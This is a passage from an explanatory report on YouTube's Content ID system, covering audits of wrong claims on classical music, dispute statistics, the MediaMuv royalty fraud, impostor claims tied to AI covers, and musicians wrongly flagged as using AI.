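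If a watermark detector were tested only on songs that carry the watermark, the result could mislead in the same way as Content ID's 97.9% figure.

### Why Content ID claims music that is free to use

Some of the wrong claims on classical music came from mistaking one recording for another, as described above. Others came from details that rights holders entered and YouTube didn't verify.

Of the 417 claims, 122 asserted rights in the composition. Each of these carried a title and the writers' names, which rights holders enter separately from the reference recording. In 78 of the 122 (64%), those details described a different piece from the one named in the claim's own title. The software had found the right music in most of these 78. One piece by Joseph Haydn, who died more than two hundred years ago, was listed as the work of Béla Bartók, who died in 1945. Somebody reading only the ownership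 details might think the music had been in copyright until recently.

Bechtold and colleagues blamed the over-enforcement on "copyright trolls", people who make false claims for money. The later draft puts more weight on incomplete and unverified data. That explanation fits the draft's figures better, because the most frequent claimant, which the researchers suspect of making false claims, appeared in only 19% of the classical claims.

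YouTube warned in its first transparency report, in 2021, that flawed or conflicting information in reference files could cause trouble between rights holders. In a later edition, it gives the example of a news channel that supplied public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover and ended up making claims against other channels that used it, including NASA's own. The software had correctly recognised the footage, but the news channel did not own it. YouTube warns that one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos.

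The 45.4% figure is a false positive rate, not the share of all Content ID claims that are wrong. That share also depends on how many uploads resemble the classical sample. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 music uploads resemble the classical sample and the other 9,900 resemble the commercial one. At the audit's rates, Content ID would claim about 45 of the classical videos and 5,410 of the commercial ones, so fewer than 1% of the claimed videos would have been claimed by mistake. If 1,000 of the 10,000 resembled the classical sample, the share would be about 8.5%.

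Nobody knows the true mix of correct and false claims, and the classical sample is unusually hard because many musicians have recorded the same old pieces, so the software has many similar performances to confuse. A teenager's original song or a video of somebody talking would probably attract far fewer false claims. But the audit suggests that false claims are routine for people who post classical performances.

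### Claims that apply in the wrong country

A claim can be right in one country and wrong in another, because copyright terms differ between countries. In the European Union, a composition stays in copyright for 70 years after the composer's death. The United States generally protects older compositions for 95 years after publication, with many complications. Shostakovich's First Symphony, published in 1927, is therefore free to use in the United States but still in copyright in the EU. His Fifth, published in 1939, is in copyright in both.

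Arnórsson and colleagues used 630 compositions by 22 composers to test whether claims reflected these differences. All were under copyright in the EU, but only some were under copyright in the United States. The researchers estimated each composition's US status using publication dates, notes from a large online archive of scores, and an AI model with web search. The available methods gave conflicting results for only 25 of the 626 compositions where they could be compared. The AI check cost less than 50 cents per composition, so YouTube could plausibly run a rough check of its own.

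The researchers found 1,696 pairings of a composition with an entry in Content ID's database that claimed it. The claim covered the United States in 49% of pairings where the composition was in the public domain there, compared with 62% where it was in copyright. The gap shrank to between 6 and 9 percentage points when the researchers compared works by the same composer. Rights holders seem to choose which countries to claim for a composer or a whole catalogue, without checking when each piece goes out of copyright.

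Every observation behind this 49% already involved a claim somewhere, so the figure does not show how often a piece in the American public domain is claimed. The other result is not necessarily a sign of error either, because a publisher that leaves the United States out of its claim may own only the European rights, while another company controls the American ones.

To run this test, the researchers had to get past Content ID's check for matching recordings, because they wanted claims on the composition and Content ID looks for a matching recording first. Whenever it found one, they removed high frequencies, altered the pitch and uploaded the music again, up to six times. Of the 4,707 recordings they processed, 1,820 eventually received a claim on the composition, 1,519 received no claim, and 1,368 still matched a recording after the last attempt.

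These numbers are some indirect evidence about evasion. Content ID could still recognise a recording after several rounds of alteration, and an uploader who escaped the recording match could still face a claim on the melody. But the researchers chose changes that would preserve the melody, which someone trying to avoid every claim would have no reason to do.

### Why few disputes do not mean few errors

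Content ID seems much more accurate in YouTube's own statistics. It processed 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes. They therefore overturned about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total.

It is tempting to treat 0.35% as the error rate, but it counts only claims that somebody disputed successfully. Suppose that *e* is the share of claims that are wrong, and *d* is the chance that a wrong claim leads to a dispute that the uploader wins. If uploaders overturn only wrong claims, then

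*e* × *d* = 0.35%.

If half of all wrong claims end in a successful dispute, 0.7% of claims are wrong. If one in ten does, the figure is 3.5%, and if one in fifty does, it is about 17%. We can't calculate *d*, the share of wrong claims that end in a successful dispute, from YouTube's totals, so we can't tell which figure is closest.

The outcome of a dispute also does not reliably show who was right. YouTube counts a dispute as successful if the claimant withdraws the claim or fails to answer within 30 days. In a small study by Berkowitz, cited by Arnórsson and colleagues, claimants released 8 of 29 claims and let the other 21 expire. Some claimants who don't answer may have valid claims that are not worth defending. Claimants can also reject the first dispute without any independent ruling. Uploaders who appealed such rejections in 2025 won 75% of the time.

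Some wrong claims disappear without a dispute. YouTube has a team that looks for faulty reference files, and when YouTube removes one, it releases all the claims based on that file. Uploaders can also cut out the music, which ends the claim without settling whether it was right. None of these figures includes the opposite error, protected recordings that nobody claimed.

YouTube presents the figures as evidence that the system works. It argues that disputes are rare and that the high success rate shows uploaders have "real recourse" when they do object. It also points out that uploaders dispute automatic claims less often than manual ones. The rates were 0.54% and 1.13% in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. The difference may be partly because the software makes better decisions. But rights holders use manual claims for videos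 that the software missed, including those with only a brief excerpt, whose uploaders may have a stronger legal argument.

Critics treat the same figures as a minimum. In *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report: Overblocking is real*, Paul Keller (2021) calculated that Content ID had made at least 2.2 million unjustified claims in the first half of 2021. He thought the real number was probably much higher, because research on takedown systems had found that few people with a good case complain. His "at least" is slightly too strong, since some of the overturned claims may have been valid ones that the claimant didn't defend, but there are good reasons to think many wronged uploaders never dispute a claim.

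EFF reported that some creators don't dispute claims because they fear a dispute could escalate into copyright strikes and make them lose their channel. One music reviewer accepted every claim to avoid months of fighting, and lost most or all of the direct income from the videos. Others may have too little at stake to dispute a claim. Rights holders chose to run advertisements on 96% of the classical claims in the audit and blocked very few videos. An uploader who earns nothing from a video loses little by letting somebody else collect the revenue, even when the claim is false.

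Some effects of copyright moderation don't appear in the statistics. If a creator leaves out a lawful excerpt because she expects a claim, there is no claim for her to dispute. Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *We Learn Through Mistakes*, interviewed creators about copyright moderation and found that most censored themselves, avoided certain material or adjusted their work before posting.

The best case for YouTube comes from Nordemann (2022), a copyright lawyer who replied to Keller. In *YouTube's first Copyright Transparency Report 2021*, he accepted that some wronged uploaders do not complain, but thought that Content ID's carefully selected users still rarely made unjustified claims. He compared them with users of YouTube's public web form for removals. Uploaders contested 5.2% of those removals, about ten times the rate for Content ID. YouTube's staff had also rejected 8.6% of the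 web form requests as abusive.

The comparison suggests that restricting access keeps out many abusers. It is less useful for measuring how often approved users are wrong, because uploaders have more reason to contest a removal, which can put their whole channel at risk, than a claim that only redirects advertising money. Nordemann also inferred that hundreds of millions of uploads had infringed copyright, because there were hundreds of millions of claims and few disputes. That inference assumes that undisputed claims are correct, which is the point in question. It also treats each claim as a separate upload, although one video can receive several claims.

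In the audit, Content ID wrongly claimed nearly half of the classical videos, at a time when uploaders were disputing fewer than 1% of claims across YouTube. Classical videos are a tiny and unusual part of the site, so the audit does not settle the argument, but it shows that a low dispute rate can coexist with very frequent errors for a particular group of uploaders. If a platform began labelling AI-made songs, the number of complaints would be an equally poor measure of how many labels were wrong, especially if musicians feared that complaining would draw more scrutiny.

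To measure the error rate directly, someone independent would have to draw a random sample of claims and investigate who owned the music and whether the use was lawful. Only YouTube can supply that sample. Nordemann, who warned that the company might select figures that suit it, noted that German law gives research organisations a right to request relevant data from platforms. The right doesn't apply where a platform has overriding interests, and the researchers have to pay a reasonable share of the costs.

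## Who makes false copyright claims, and how do they succeed?

YouTube takes claims of ownership on trust, so someone who registers another person's song as their own will get accurate matches and collect money from the matched videos. Two men in the United States did this for nearly five years and took more than $23 million.

### How MediaMuv claimed 50,000 songs

In 2016 Webster Batista Fernandez noticed that nobody was collecting advertising revenue on many songs available online. He admitted in his *Plea Agreement* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, 2022) that he began uploading such songs to YouTube, claiming to own them and receiving royalties. In early 2017 he and a partner, Jose Teran, set up a company called MediaMuv to do the same on a much larger scale.

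To do that, they needed the tools that YouTube reserves for selected rights holders. In February 2017 Batista emailed YouTube from a Hotmail address, signed the message with someone else's name, and claimed that MediaMuv owned more than 50,000 songs. YouTube looks for applicants with large catalogues, so claiming that many songs strengthened the application. According to the plea agreement, MediaMuv then signed a contract with YouTube and another with a company that would help administer the songs. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution* says instead that MediaMuv never joined Content ID directly and worked through a trusted company that had access, but in both accounts MediaMuv got in by lying about what it owned.

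Batista and Teran hired people to find more songs. At one point they had five to eight workers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona's *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2023). The workers used a browser tool to find Latin music on YouTube that wasn't earning anyone money. They downloaded each song and invented a record label for it, such as "J & C records". The two men uploaded the songs through MediaMuv's account and gave the workers a share of the royalties. The matching software had nothing to detect, because each file contained the song MediaMuv said it did.

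In July 2017, apparently after someone asked for proof, the men forged three contracts with companies that supposedly managed artists and sent them to YouTube and the administrator to keep the scheme going. They also sent emails in the names of invented employees. When one person accused MediaMuv of taking his royalties, Teran refused to pay, insisted that he had contracts, and offered to "keep discussing this in front of a federal judge".

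The choice of songs probably kept such complaints rare. A musician who has never collected revenue from YouTube sees no fall in income when somebody else starts collecting it. The men received $23,464,450 from 50,000 songs, an average of about $470 a song, or roughly $100 a year, although the popular ones must have earned far more. Most of the victims also lived outside the United States.

The criminal investigation did not quickly stop YouTube's payments to MediaMuv. Investigators interviewed Teran in October 2019, but YouTube was still paying when a grand jury indicted both men in November 2021. Twelve days after Teran received his summons, another $285,344 arrived in an account he controlled, and he moved about $191,000 of it to a new bank. YouTube withheld further payments after he appeared in court the next day.

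Both men pleaded guilty. In June 2023, a federal judge sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties*, 2023). In August, the judge sentenced Batista to 46 months and three years of supervised release (U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, *Judgment in a Criminal Case*, 2023). Hundreds of artists came forward after the prosecution began. TorrentFreak reports that the court ordered the men to pay $3.3 million in restitution, about a seventh of what they had taken.

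MediaMuv was unusual mainly for its size and boldness. People who manage digital music rights told the trade magazine Billboard that they knew of many similar schemes. According to Billboard's *How Did Two Unknown Latin Music Operators Make $23 Million From YouTube* (2022), fraudsters often claim only a small share of a song, one that they think nobody has properly claimed. This is especially common with rights in compositions. If a song has four writers and only three have registered their shares, a stranger who claims the fourth may go unnoticed for years.

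### One name on 81 classical claims

The audit by Arnórsson and colleagues is a harder case because nobody has confessed. Content ID made 417 claims on their classical uploads, none of them valid. The name LatinAutorPerf appeared on 81 of these claims, and the next most frequent claimant, Universal's music publishing business, appeared on 40. LatinAutorPerf is listed as a publisher, and publishers claim rights in compositions. If all 81 claims were of that kind, its name was on about two thirds of the 122 composition claims in the sample.

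The researchers accuse LatinAutorPerf of systematically claiming compositions that it neither owns nor represents. They call this copyfraud, which means falsely asserting copyright over works that are free to use or belong to others. Part of their evidence is that its claims named the wrong composers, as with the Haydn piece credited to Bartók. They also cite Reddit complaints from people who had received its claims on classical pieces, freely licensed music and even music they had written themselves.

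The researchers reasoned that wrong claims scattered among many rights holders would suggest careless records, and claims concentrated in a few would suggest deliberate or negligent misrepresentation. The result was mixed. LatinAutorPerf stood out, but there were 77 claimants, including all three major labels. The researchers attribute the major labels' claims mainly to software confusing one recording with another, so their case against LatinAutorPerf depends heavily on those wrong composers' names.

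An innocent organisation could produce the same pattern if it managed rights for many publishers, because it would take on the errors in their catalogues. One of the two names that appeared only alongside LatinAutorPerf's was UBEM, a Brazilian union of music publishers. The uploads were private, so the 81 claims came automatically from information already in the database, without anybody at LatinAutorPerf deciding to claim each video.

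The audit is therefore good evidence that LatinAutorPerf's entries were wrong, but much weaker evidence that anyone entered them dishonestly. An uploader loses the same revenue either way, but the right fix depends on the cause. Better data checks would catch careless entries, while a fraudster might respond by making false entries more convincing, as MediaMuv did with its forged contracts.

### AI imitations and claims on a musician's own videos

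A fraudster could in principle use AI to imitate a musician's recordings, register the imitations, and then file copyright claims against the originals. Two cases from 2026 come close to this, but neither shows that it happened.

Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina, posts performances of old ballads on YouTube. In January she found songs on her Spotify profile that she had recorded but never uploaded there, and the vocals sounded wrong. She suspected that someone had made AI covers from her YouTube videos. O'Brien (2026, *A folk musician became a target for AI fakes*) ran one of the songs through two AI-content detectors, and the results seemed to support her suspicion.

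Then, on 25 March, someone using the name Murphy Rider uploaded videos to YouTube through Vydia, a distributor with access to Content ID. The videos never became public, but the uploader used them to claim several of Campbell's own videos, according to Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026). YouTube notified her that she was sharing the revenue from her video of "Darling Corey" with the music's "copyright owners". The ballads are in the public domain, so the only copyright involved was in her own recordings.

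Vydia's founder, Roy LaManna, said that the AI covers and the claims were separate incidents. He thought somebody had noticed that Campbell's recordings were missing from the fingerprint databases and had registered them first. MediaMuv exploited the same gap. LaManna's explanation is the more likely one, since a copy of her recording would make a better reference file than an imitation. It would also explain the timing, because Rolling Stone published an article about Campbell and her AI impersonators on the day the videos arrived.

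But in the audit, Content ID often mistook one performance of a classical piece for another, and it might mistake a singer's own performance of an old ballad for an AI cover in the same way. So LaManna went too far in arguing that a claim requires an exact match and that an AI version could therefore never lead to one.

Vydia released the claims and banned the user. LaManna also said that only 0.02% of the company's more than 6 million claims had proved invalid, which he called amazing by industry standards. That is still about 1,200 claims, and like YouTube's dispute figures, it excludes wrong claims that nobody discovered.

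The other case involved a legal removal request, which takes the whole video down. Samantha Shokin recorded a 50-second version of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko" during the pandemic, and her video had about 125,000 views when YouTube removed it in October 2026. Gault (2026), in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*, traced the removal to Media Nov Records, a 500-channel company that he describes as an AI content mill. YouTube rejected both of Shokin's formal objections and told her to contact the company, which did not reply.

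Media Nov replied after a reporter contacted it. According to TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026), Media Nov asked Shokin to prove the recording was hers and raised the rights of Philip Koutev, a composer who popularised an arrangement of the song in 1963. Minutes later it withdrew its request, explaining that the video had received no views. The video was back online about a day later, but Media Nov said it still intended to take legal action.

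Media Nov did not answer when asked which work in its catalogue prompted the complaint, so it is unknown whether AI played a role, but the cause may have been more ordinary. Before the removal, Shokin had discovered that the company Loopmasters was selling her voice in a sample pack, and that dozens of electronic tracks used it. If Media Nov distributed one of those tracks, matching software could have linked that track to her original. YouTube gives a similar example of an invalid Content ID claim, in which a partner supplies a song built on a beat it has licensed but does not own exclusively.

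### What YouTube's abuse figures count

Shokin's case shows that a removal request can achieve a lot without any access to Content ID. Any copyright owner, or anyone pretending to be one, can send a request through YouTube's public web form. YouTube describes several common kinds of abuser. Impersonators use fake names or email addresses, and some pretend to be a celebrity or a large company. Others want to remove a competitor's videos or bury criticism. "Backdaters" pretend to have made a work before its real creator did. YouTube closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for attempting to abuse its copyright tools.

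The table gives YouTube's figures for the second half of 2023. The first two percentage columns are shares of the videos that people asked YouTube to remove. The last is the share of removals that uploaders formally contested.

| Tool | Access | Likely false claim of ownership | Invalid for another reason | Contested by uploader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | Open | 6.17% | 6.48% | 7.5% |
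| Copyright Match Tool | Limited | 0.96% | 4.04% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise Webform | Limited | 0.00% | 1.34% | 1.5% |

YouTube calculates that attempted abuse was more than ten times as common through the web form as through its other removal tools combined. It publishes no comparable figure for Content ID.

The gap supports Nordemann's argument that carefully selected users abuse such tools less. The groups rank in the same order by uploaders' objections, and those figures do not depend on YouTube's reviewers recognising abuse. But large companies also send many requests and have more to lose if YouTube withdraws their access, so the same rules might work less well on a wider group of users.

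The abuse rates also count only attempts that YouTube caught and rejected. A false request that persuades the reviewers counts as a successful removal. A rate of 0.00% could therefore mean either that all users were honest or that nobody caught the dishonest ones. A published abuse rate for Content ID would have had the same weakness during MediaMuv's most profitable years.

People who abuse the web form usually get no advertising revenue from it. They want to remove a video or hurt a rival, so they are a better guide than MediaMuv to who might attack an AI provenance scheme. Calling a song AI-made would not earn the accuser royalties, but it could damage another musician's reputation. The accuser might forge a watermark, sign a false record, or get the song into a register of AI outputs.

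### Who should be allowed to make claims?

YouTube's main argument for restricting Content ID is that a bad reference file does far more harm than a false web form request, which usually affects one video or a handful. Suppose that one reference file in 1,000 is false and that each false file catches 2,000 videos. A thousand new files would lead to 2,000 wrongly claimed videos. At the 2023 rate, a thousand videos reported through the web form would include about 62 false requests, and YouTube caught all the false requests counted in that rate. Content ID could therefore do far more damage than the web form even if a much smaller share of its use were abusive.

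Yet only 4,454 organisations actively used Content ID, according to 2025 figures that Arnórsson and colleagues cite. Keeping other owners out gives fraudsters more to steal. MediaMuv's workers looked for songs that nobody was monetising, and LaManna thinks whoever claimed Campbell's videos did much the same. If a recording has no reference file, the first person to supply one may collect the money, whether or not they own the song. Distributors can check new deliveries against fingerprint databases, and TikTok's distribution service announced in April 2026 that it would. But that check will not expose a stolen song that the real owner has never registered.

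The restriction is also easier to get around than you would expect from the small number of partners, because YouTube depends on distributors to vet the independent musicians who reach Content ID through them. The person who claimed Campbell's videos needed only an account with Vydia, not YouTube's approval. YouTube says it cannot determine who holds a copyright, and a distributor with thousands of small customers may not be much better able to do so.

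Arnórsson and colleagues warn that simply opening Content ID to more people could increase fraud, and they discuss several narrower reforms. Cheaper access through distributors or collective organisations would protect more musicians, but it would also give people like "Murphy Rider" more ways to get access. Clear admission rules with a right of appeal would be fairer to small owners, but they would not have stopped MediaMuv, which looked like an ideal applicant. Auditing intermediaries is more promising, because both MediaMuv and Campbell's impostor used one.

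The researchers also suggest letting small owners register their work and see where it appears, but requiring them to pass a stricter check before they can block a video or take its revenue. Campbell could then have registered her recordings before the impostor did. If the impostor had registered them first, they could only have seen a list of her videos until they passed the check. All these reforms cost money, and the researchers leave open whether YouTube, rights holders or users should pay.

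The stricter check would need to go beyond documents, since MediaMuv could forge those. Contacting the artists behind all 50,000 songs would be expensive, but a random sample would probably be enough. If a fifth of a catalogue is stolen, the chance that 20 randomly chosen songs are all genuine is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. MediaMuv would almost certainly have failed such a test. YouTube or the distributor would need to repeat it, though, because a claimant could register genuine songs first and add stolen ones later.

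## What happens when someone disputes a wrong claim?

Stricter checks on claimants would prevent some false claims, but an uploader who has already received one has to dispute it. YouTube lets the claimant make the first two decisions on the dispute. A court can make the final decision, but very few disputes get that far.

### From a dispute to a court

Suppose a pianist uploads her own performance of a Bach suite, and Content ID wrongly matches it to a label's recording. The label has chosen to run advertisements on matching videos and collect the revenue. When the pianist disputes the claim, the label has 30 days to respond. According to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, the label can release the claim, reinstate it, or ask YouTube to remove the video. If the label doesn't respond in time, the claim expires.

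If the label reinstates the claim, the pianist can appeal, although she may have to complete a one-time verification first. Under the rules in YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim*, the label then has seven days to respond. It can't reinstate the claim again, so it must either drop it or send a formal removal request, which would take down the video and put a strike on her channel. The label can schedule the removal for a week later, and during that week she can avoid the strike by deleting the video or cancelling her appeal. If she cancels, the claim stays and she can't appeal it again.

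Once YouTube has removed the video, the pianist can file a counter-notice, a legal request to restore it. YouTube checks that the counter-notice is complete and explains her right to use the music, then forwards it to the label. The label has 10 business days to show that it has taken legal action. YouTube accepts a lawsuit that asks a court to stop her from using the music, but not one that asks only for money (*Respond to a counter notification*). If she lives in the United States, the label can instead go to the Copyright Claims Board, part of the US Copyright Office. If the label does neither, YouTube restores the video.

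| Stage | Who decides | Time limit | If the claimant does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute | Claimant | 30 days | The claim ends |
| Appeal | Claimant | 7 days | The claim ends |
| Removal request | YouTube checks its validity | Immediate, or 7 days later if the claimant chooses | Does not apply |
| Counter-notice | YouTube checks it, then the claimant decides whether to sue | 10 business days | The video returns |
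| Legal action | A court or the Claims Board | Set by the court or board | Does not apply |

YouTube lets the claimant judge the dispute because YouTube doesn't know who has licensed what, or whether a use counts as fair. That is a good reason when the dispute is about a private contract, but a weaker one when someone claims the rights in a Bach composition, which is long out of copyright.

In the second half of 2023, YouTube rejected 75.8% of counter-notices across all its removal tools and forwarded only 21.4% to claimants. Some rejections are easy to understand, such as YouTube's example of an uploader who argued only that they had credited the copyright owner. But when YouTube rejects a counter-notice, the claimant never has to choose between suing and letting the video return.

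### How 12.8 million disputes ended

Uploaders lost about 4.2 million of the 12,840,608 disputes they filed in 2025, but won 75% of their appeals. TorrentFreak reports that 10,698 cases reached the last stage and that fewer than 1% of these led to a lawsuit, so there were at most 106 lawsuits.

YouTube's figures for the second half of 2023 show where the rest dropped out.

| Outcome, July to December 2023 | Number |
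|---|---|
| Claims disputed | 4,180,335 |
| Disputes the uploader lost | 1,405,147 |
| Lost disputes the uploader appealed | 84,665 |
| All appeals, including those that skipped the first stage | 179,008 |
| Appeals the uploader lost | 81,833 |
| Lost appeals that led to removal of the video | 13,486 |
| Counter-notices filed after those removals | 2,996 |

The biggest drop came after the first rejection, when uploaders gave up on 94% of the disputes they had lost. Later, in 68,347 of the 81,833 lost appeals, the uploader cancelled the appeal or somebody deleted the video before a removal could take effect. Some of these uploaders probably realised they were wrong, while others may have been right but unwilling to risk a strike.

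Many uploaders won only because the claimant didn't answer, which also counts as a successful dispute. This happened in most of Berkowitz's cases, but YouTube doesn't publish a separate total for unanswered disputes. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report* takes the high success rate as a sign that claimants don't automatically reject objections, but calls it "dubious" to describe a 30-day wait as a result in the uploader's favour. Both points are reasonable, because a claimant who doesn't answer loses the claim but has had a month to decide whether the video was worth any effort.

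The small number of lawsuits doesn't show that nearly all of these uploaders got their videos back. In the 2023 data, the last stage counts all the counter-notices that uploaders filed, including any that YouTube rejected. If YouTube counted the 10,698 cases the same way, some of those claimants never had to decide whether to sue, because YouTube had rejected the counter-notice.

### What a 30-day wait costs

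A disputed YouTube video used to earn nothing for either side during the dispute. YouTube acknowledged that this was especially frustrating when the claim turned out to be wrong and the video had got most of its views in the first few days. Now, if both sides want ads, YouTube keeps them running, holds the revenue separately and pays it to whoever wins.

According to YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*, if an uploader disputes a claim within five days, YouTube holds all the revenue earned since the claim began. If the uploader disputes it later, YouTube releases the earlier revenue to the claimant and holds only what the video earns from the day of the dispute. The uploader faces another five-day limit when deciding whether to appeal a rejected dispute.

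Suppose a critic's video review of a new album would normally earn $1,000: $700 in the first week, $200 during the rest of the first 30 days, and $100 later. A wrong claim arrives on the day of publication, and the critic eventually wins the dispute. In this hypothetical example, viewers who find the video blocked don't come back.

| What happens | Critic eventually receives | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
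| Claimant runs advertisements, critic disputes on day 3 | $1,000, most of it about a month late | None |
| Claimant runs advertisements, critic disputes on day 8 | $300 | $700 |
| Claimant blocks the video, critic wins after 7 days | $300 | $700 |
| Claimant blocks the video, critic wins after 30 days | $100 | $900 |

The hold itself costs the critic little, since borrowing $700 for a month at 20% annual interest would cost about $12. The serious losses come from disputing too late or being unable to show the video at all. Because YouTube checks for matches before publication, the pianist could wait for a decision and then publish her Bach suite to much the same audience, but a review of this week's album may not have an audience next month.

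Uploaders can shorten the wait for a blocked video by going straight to an appeal. Tubefilter's *YouTube cuts Content ID appeal period from 30 days to seven* reports that they previously had to wait up to 30 days for an answer to the dispute and up to 30 more for the appeal. But a claimant who rejects the appeal can send a removal request, and a valid request brings a strike. YouTube also blocks any Short between one and three minutes long while a claim on it is active, even if the claimant only wanted revenue.

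### Is there a backlog?

YouTube's transparency reports count how disputes end but don't show how long they take or how many are pending. The report for late 2022 mentions a queue of potential claims that need manual review, but it doesn't give the queue's length, and this review happens before there is a claim to dispute. Creators have told EFF that YouTube sometimes takes much longer than 30 days to release a claim or restore a video. Their complaints suggest that some cases overrun but don't show how many.

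Uploaders filed about 35,000 disputes a day in 2025. If claimants took ten days on average to respond, about 350,000 disputes would be open at any time, and if every dispute ran for the full 30 days allowed, there would be just over a million. Each of the 4,454 organisations that actively used Content ID would receive about eight new disputes a day if they were spread evenly, though the largest must receive far more.

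The delay in a YouTube dispute comes mostly from the deadlines in the rules. A dispute that used every deadline would take about 58 days: 30 for the initial dispute, seven for the appeal, seven for a scheduled removal and about 14 for the counter-notice. That excludes the time the uploader spends on each step and the time YouTube spends checking the paperwork. A large number of open disputes would not necessarily be a backlog, because a claimant with too few staff loses any dispute it hasn't answered after 30 days, so its queue can't grow indefinitely.

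### Why people accept wrong claims

According to EFF, people who make videos for a living greatly fear that a dispute will end in a strike because they can't easily move elsewhere if they lose their channel. They need the audience that YouTube provides to attract sponsors and paying fans. Chris Person, who makes a show of video game clips, had already rebuilt his channel once after losing his job at the website that hosted the show. He told EFF he would do anything to avoid rebuilding it again.

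YouTube's figures suggest that this fear is exaggerated for first disputes but more reasonable for appeals. In late 2023, uploaders started about 4.27 million disputes and direct appeals. Lost appeals led to 13,486 removals, or about one for every 317 of those cases. YouTube says claimants very rarely respond to a first dispute by requesting removal. Among appeals alone, the rate was about one in 13, even after many uploaders had backed out. Someone whose income depends on one channel might sensibly refuse that risk even if they believe the claim is wrong.

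Other creators find the process confusing or intrusive. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) analysed 135 videos in which YouTubers complained about copyright enforcement. They mentioned strikes in 106 videos, criticised the appeal system in 46, and raised privacy concerns in 13, since the process can require an uploader to give the claimant a name and postal address. One film channel described creators as "guilty until proven innocent".

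Half of the videos, 68, discussed going public as a solution, almost as many as the 74 that discussed appealing. The music teacher Rick Beato said that "the only recourse is to go to Twitter". Going public works best for people who already have an audience. The sample includes only people angry enough to make a video, so it can't show how many others stay silent or why.

YouTube creators who made complaint videos objected to manual claims and reports almost twice as often as automated ones, although Content ID accounted for 98% of copyright claims on the site. Many automated claims may be too trivial to make a video about. An uploader who would earn $2 from a holiday video has little reason to study the rules on fair use, and is unlikely to appear in either the complaint videos or EFF's interviews with professional creators.

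In *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021), YouTube highlighted the low dispute rate, which it treats as a sign that most claims are right. That is probably true of claims on ordinary pop songs.

The appeal figures weaken the argument that a claim is probably right if nobody disputes it. Uploaders won 54% of appeals in late 2023, yet they didn't appeal 1.3 million of the disputes they had lost. Those who appealed probably had stronger cases on average, and some appeals concerned blocked videos that had skipped the initial dispute stage. Still, uploaders are unlikely to have predicted the results so well that they appealed every dispute they could have won. The lack of an appeal is therefore poor evidence that a claim was right, and the lack of a dispute is probably not much better.

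### Proving that a song is not AI-made

The pianist at least knows what she has to answer, because YouTube shows her who claimed the video and what content they say it uses. She can reply that Bach's music is out of copyright and that the recording is her own. Another uploader might produce a licence. A musician accused of using AI may have no original work to compare with their own. They have to prove that they didn't use AI, often in answer to a score from a detector. In *Human Enough?*, King (2026) warns that platforms can treat those scores as verdicts.

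In 2026, TuneCore, which delivers musicians' work to streaming services, refused to distribute veteran Jamaican dancehall artist Papa Michigan's album *So Many Roads* because of one track, "Who Can Be Against Me". Jamaica Gleaner's *‘AI false positive becoming more common in music’* (2026) reports that TuneCore told him its reviewers had found "indicators suggesting the use of generative AI tools" trained on improperly licensed data.

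Michigan appealed, insisted that the track was made entirely by humans, and asked for a human moderator. He also posted a video showing the studio and the musicians who had played on it. He then removed the song and released the rest of the album on 14 August. His account and video are persuasive, but neither can rule out that somebody used an AI tool at some point.

The American metal band Zao had more success with its dispute. In April 2026 its distributor, TuneCore, accused the band of using generative AI on a new release. Zao had used the company for more than a decade but, according to VICE, couldn't reach a person who would explain the accusation. The band posted an image of its recording session and pointed out the audible breaths and the drumming mistakes it had left in. "If we were using AI it did its job poorly", the band wrote, as quoted in Metal Anarchy's *Zao* (2026). TuneCore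 then cleared the release. The band credited its public complaints for the reversal, so the publicity may have mattered more than the evidence.

Heaven's Metal Magazine's *ZAO Flagged for Generative AI as Music Enters a New Age* (2026) observes that flaws in a recording now serve as proof of human work. That helps a band that records live and leaves its mistakes in, but not a producer whose drums are perfectly in time and whose vocals are heavily Auto-Tuned. Evon Mullings, who manages the Jamaica Music Society, told the Gleaner that such drums and vocals can each lead detection software to mistake human music for AI. The musicians most likely to be falsely accused may therefore have the least evidence of this kind.

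Some distributors let artists appeal. In *My release was flagged as AI-generated. How do I prove it isn't?*, Ditto Music asks for two kinds of evidence. One is proof of an active career, such as old social media accounts, concert footage and press coverage. The other is proof of the work itself, such as project files, rough demos, separate instrument tracks or a recording of the production process.

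Project files are better evidence than a long career because they concern the song in question. A long career shows only that the musician is real, and real musicians can use AI. Relying on it also puts a teenager releasing a first song at a disadvantage. But even project files are not conclusive, since a dishonest musician could build a convincing project around AI-generated audio and an honest one may have deleted the files years ago.

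A date can occasionally settle part of the question. Lee Neitzel, an American musician, asked 210 strangers to judge his new version of a song he had first released in 2010. About 10% of the responses mentioned AI, and some listeners doubted that he had written it, according to *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The original release shows that the song existed long before today's AI music generators, but not that he made the new recording without them. Under the rules TuneCore's parent company announced in April 2026, even partial use of an unlicensed AI model can disqualify a release.

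Delay also hurts the accused musician. A copyright claim on the pianist's video lapses if the claimant ignores her dispute for 30 days, but a musician's song stays unreleased for as long as the distributor doesn't respond. Distributors could change this by setting a deadline after which they would release the song unless a staff member had reviewed the evidence and explained the objection. Some AI-made songs would get through, but the distributor could still withdraw them later.

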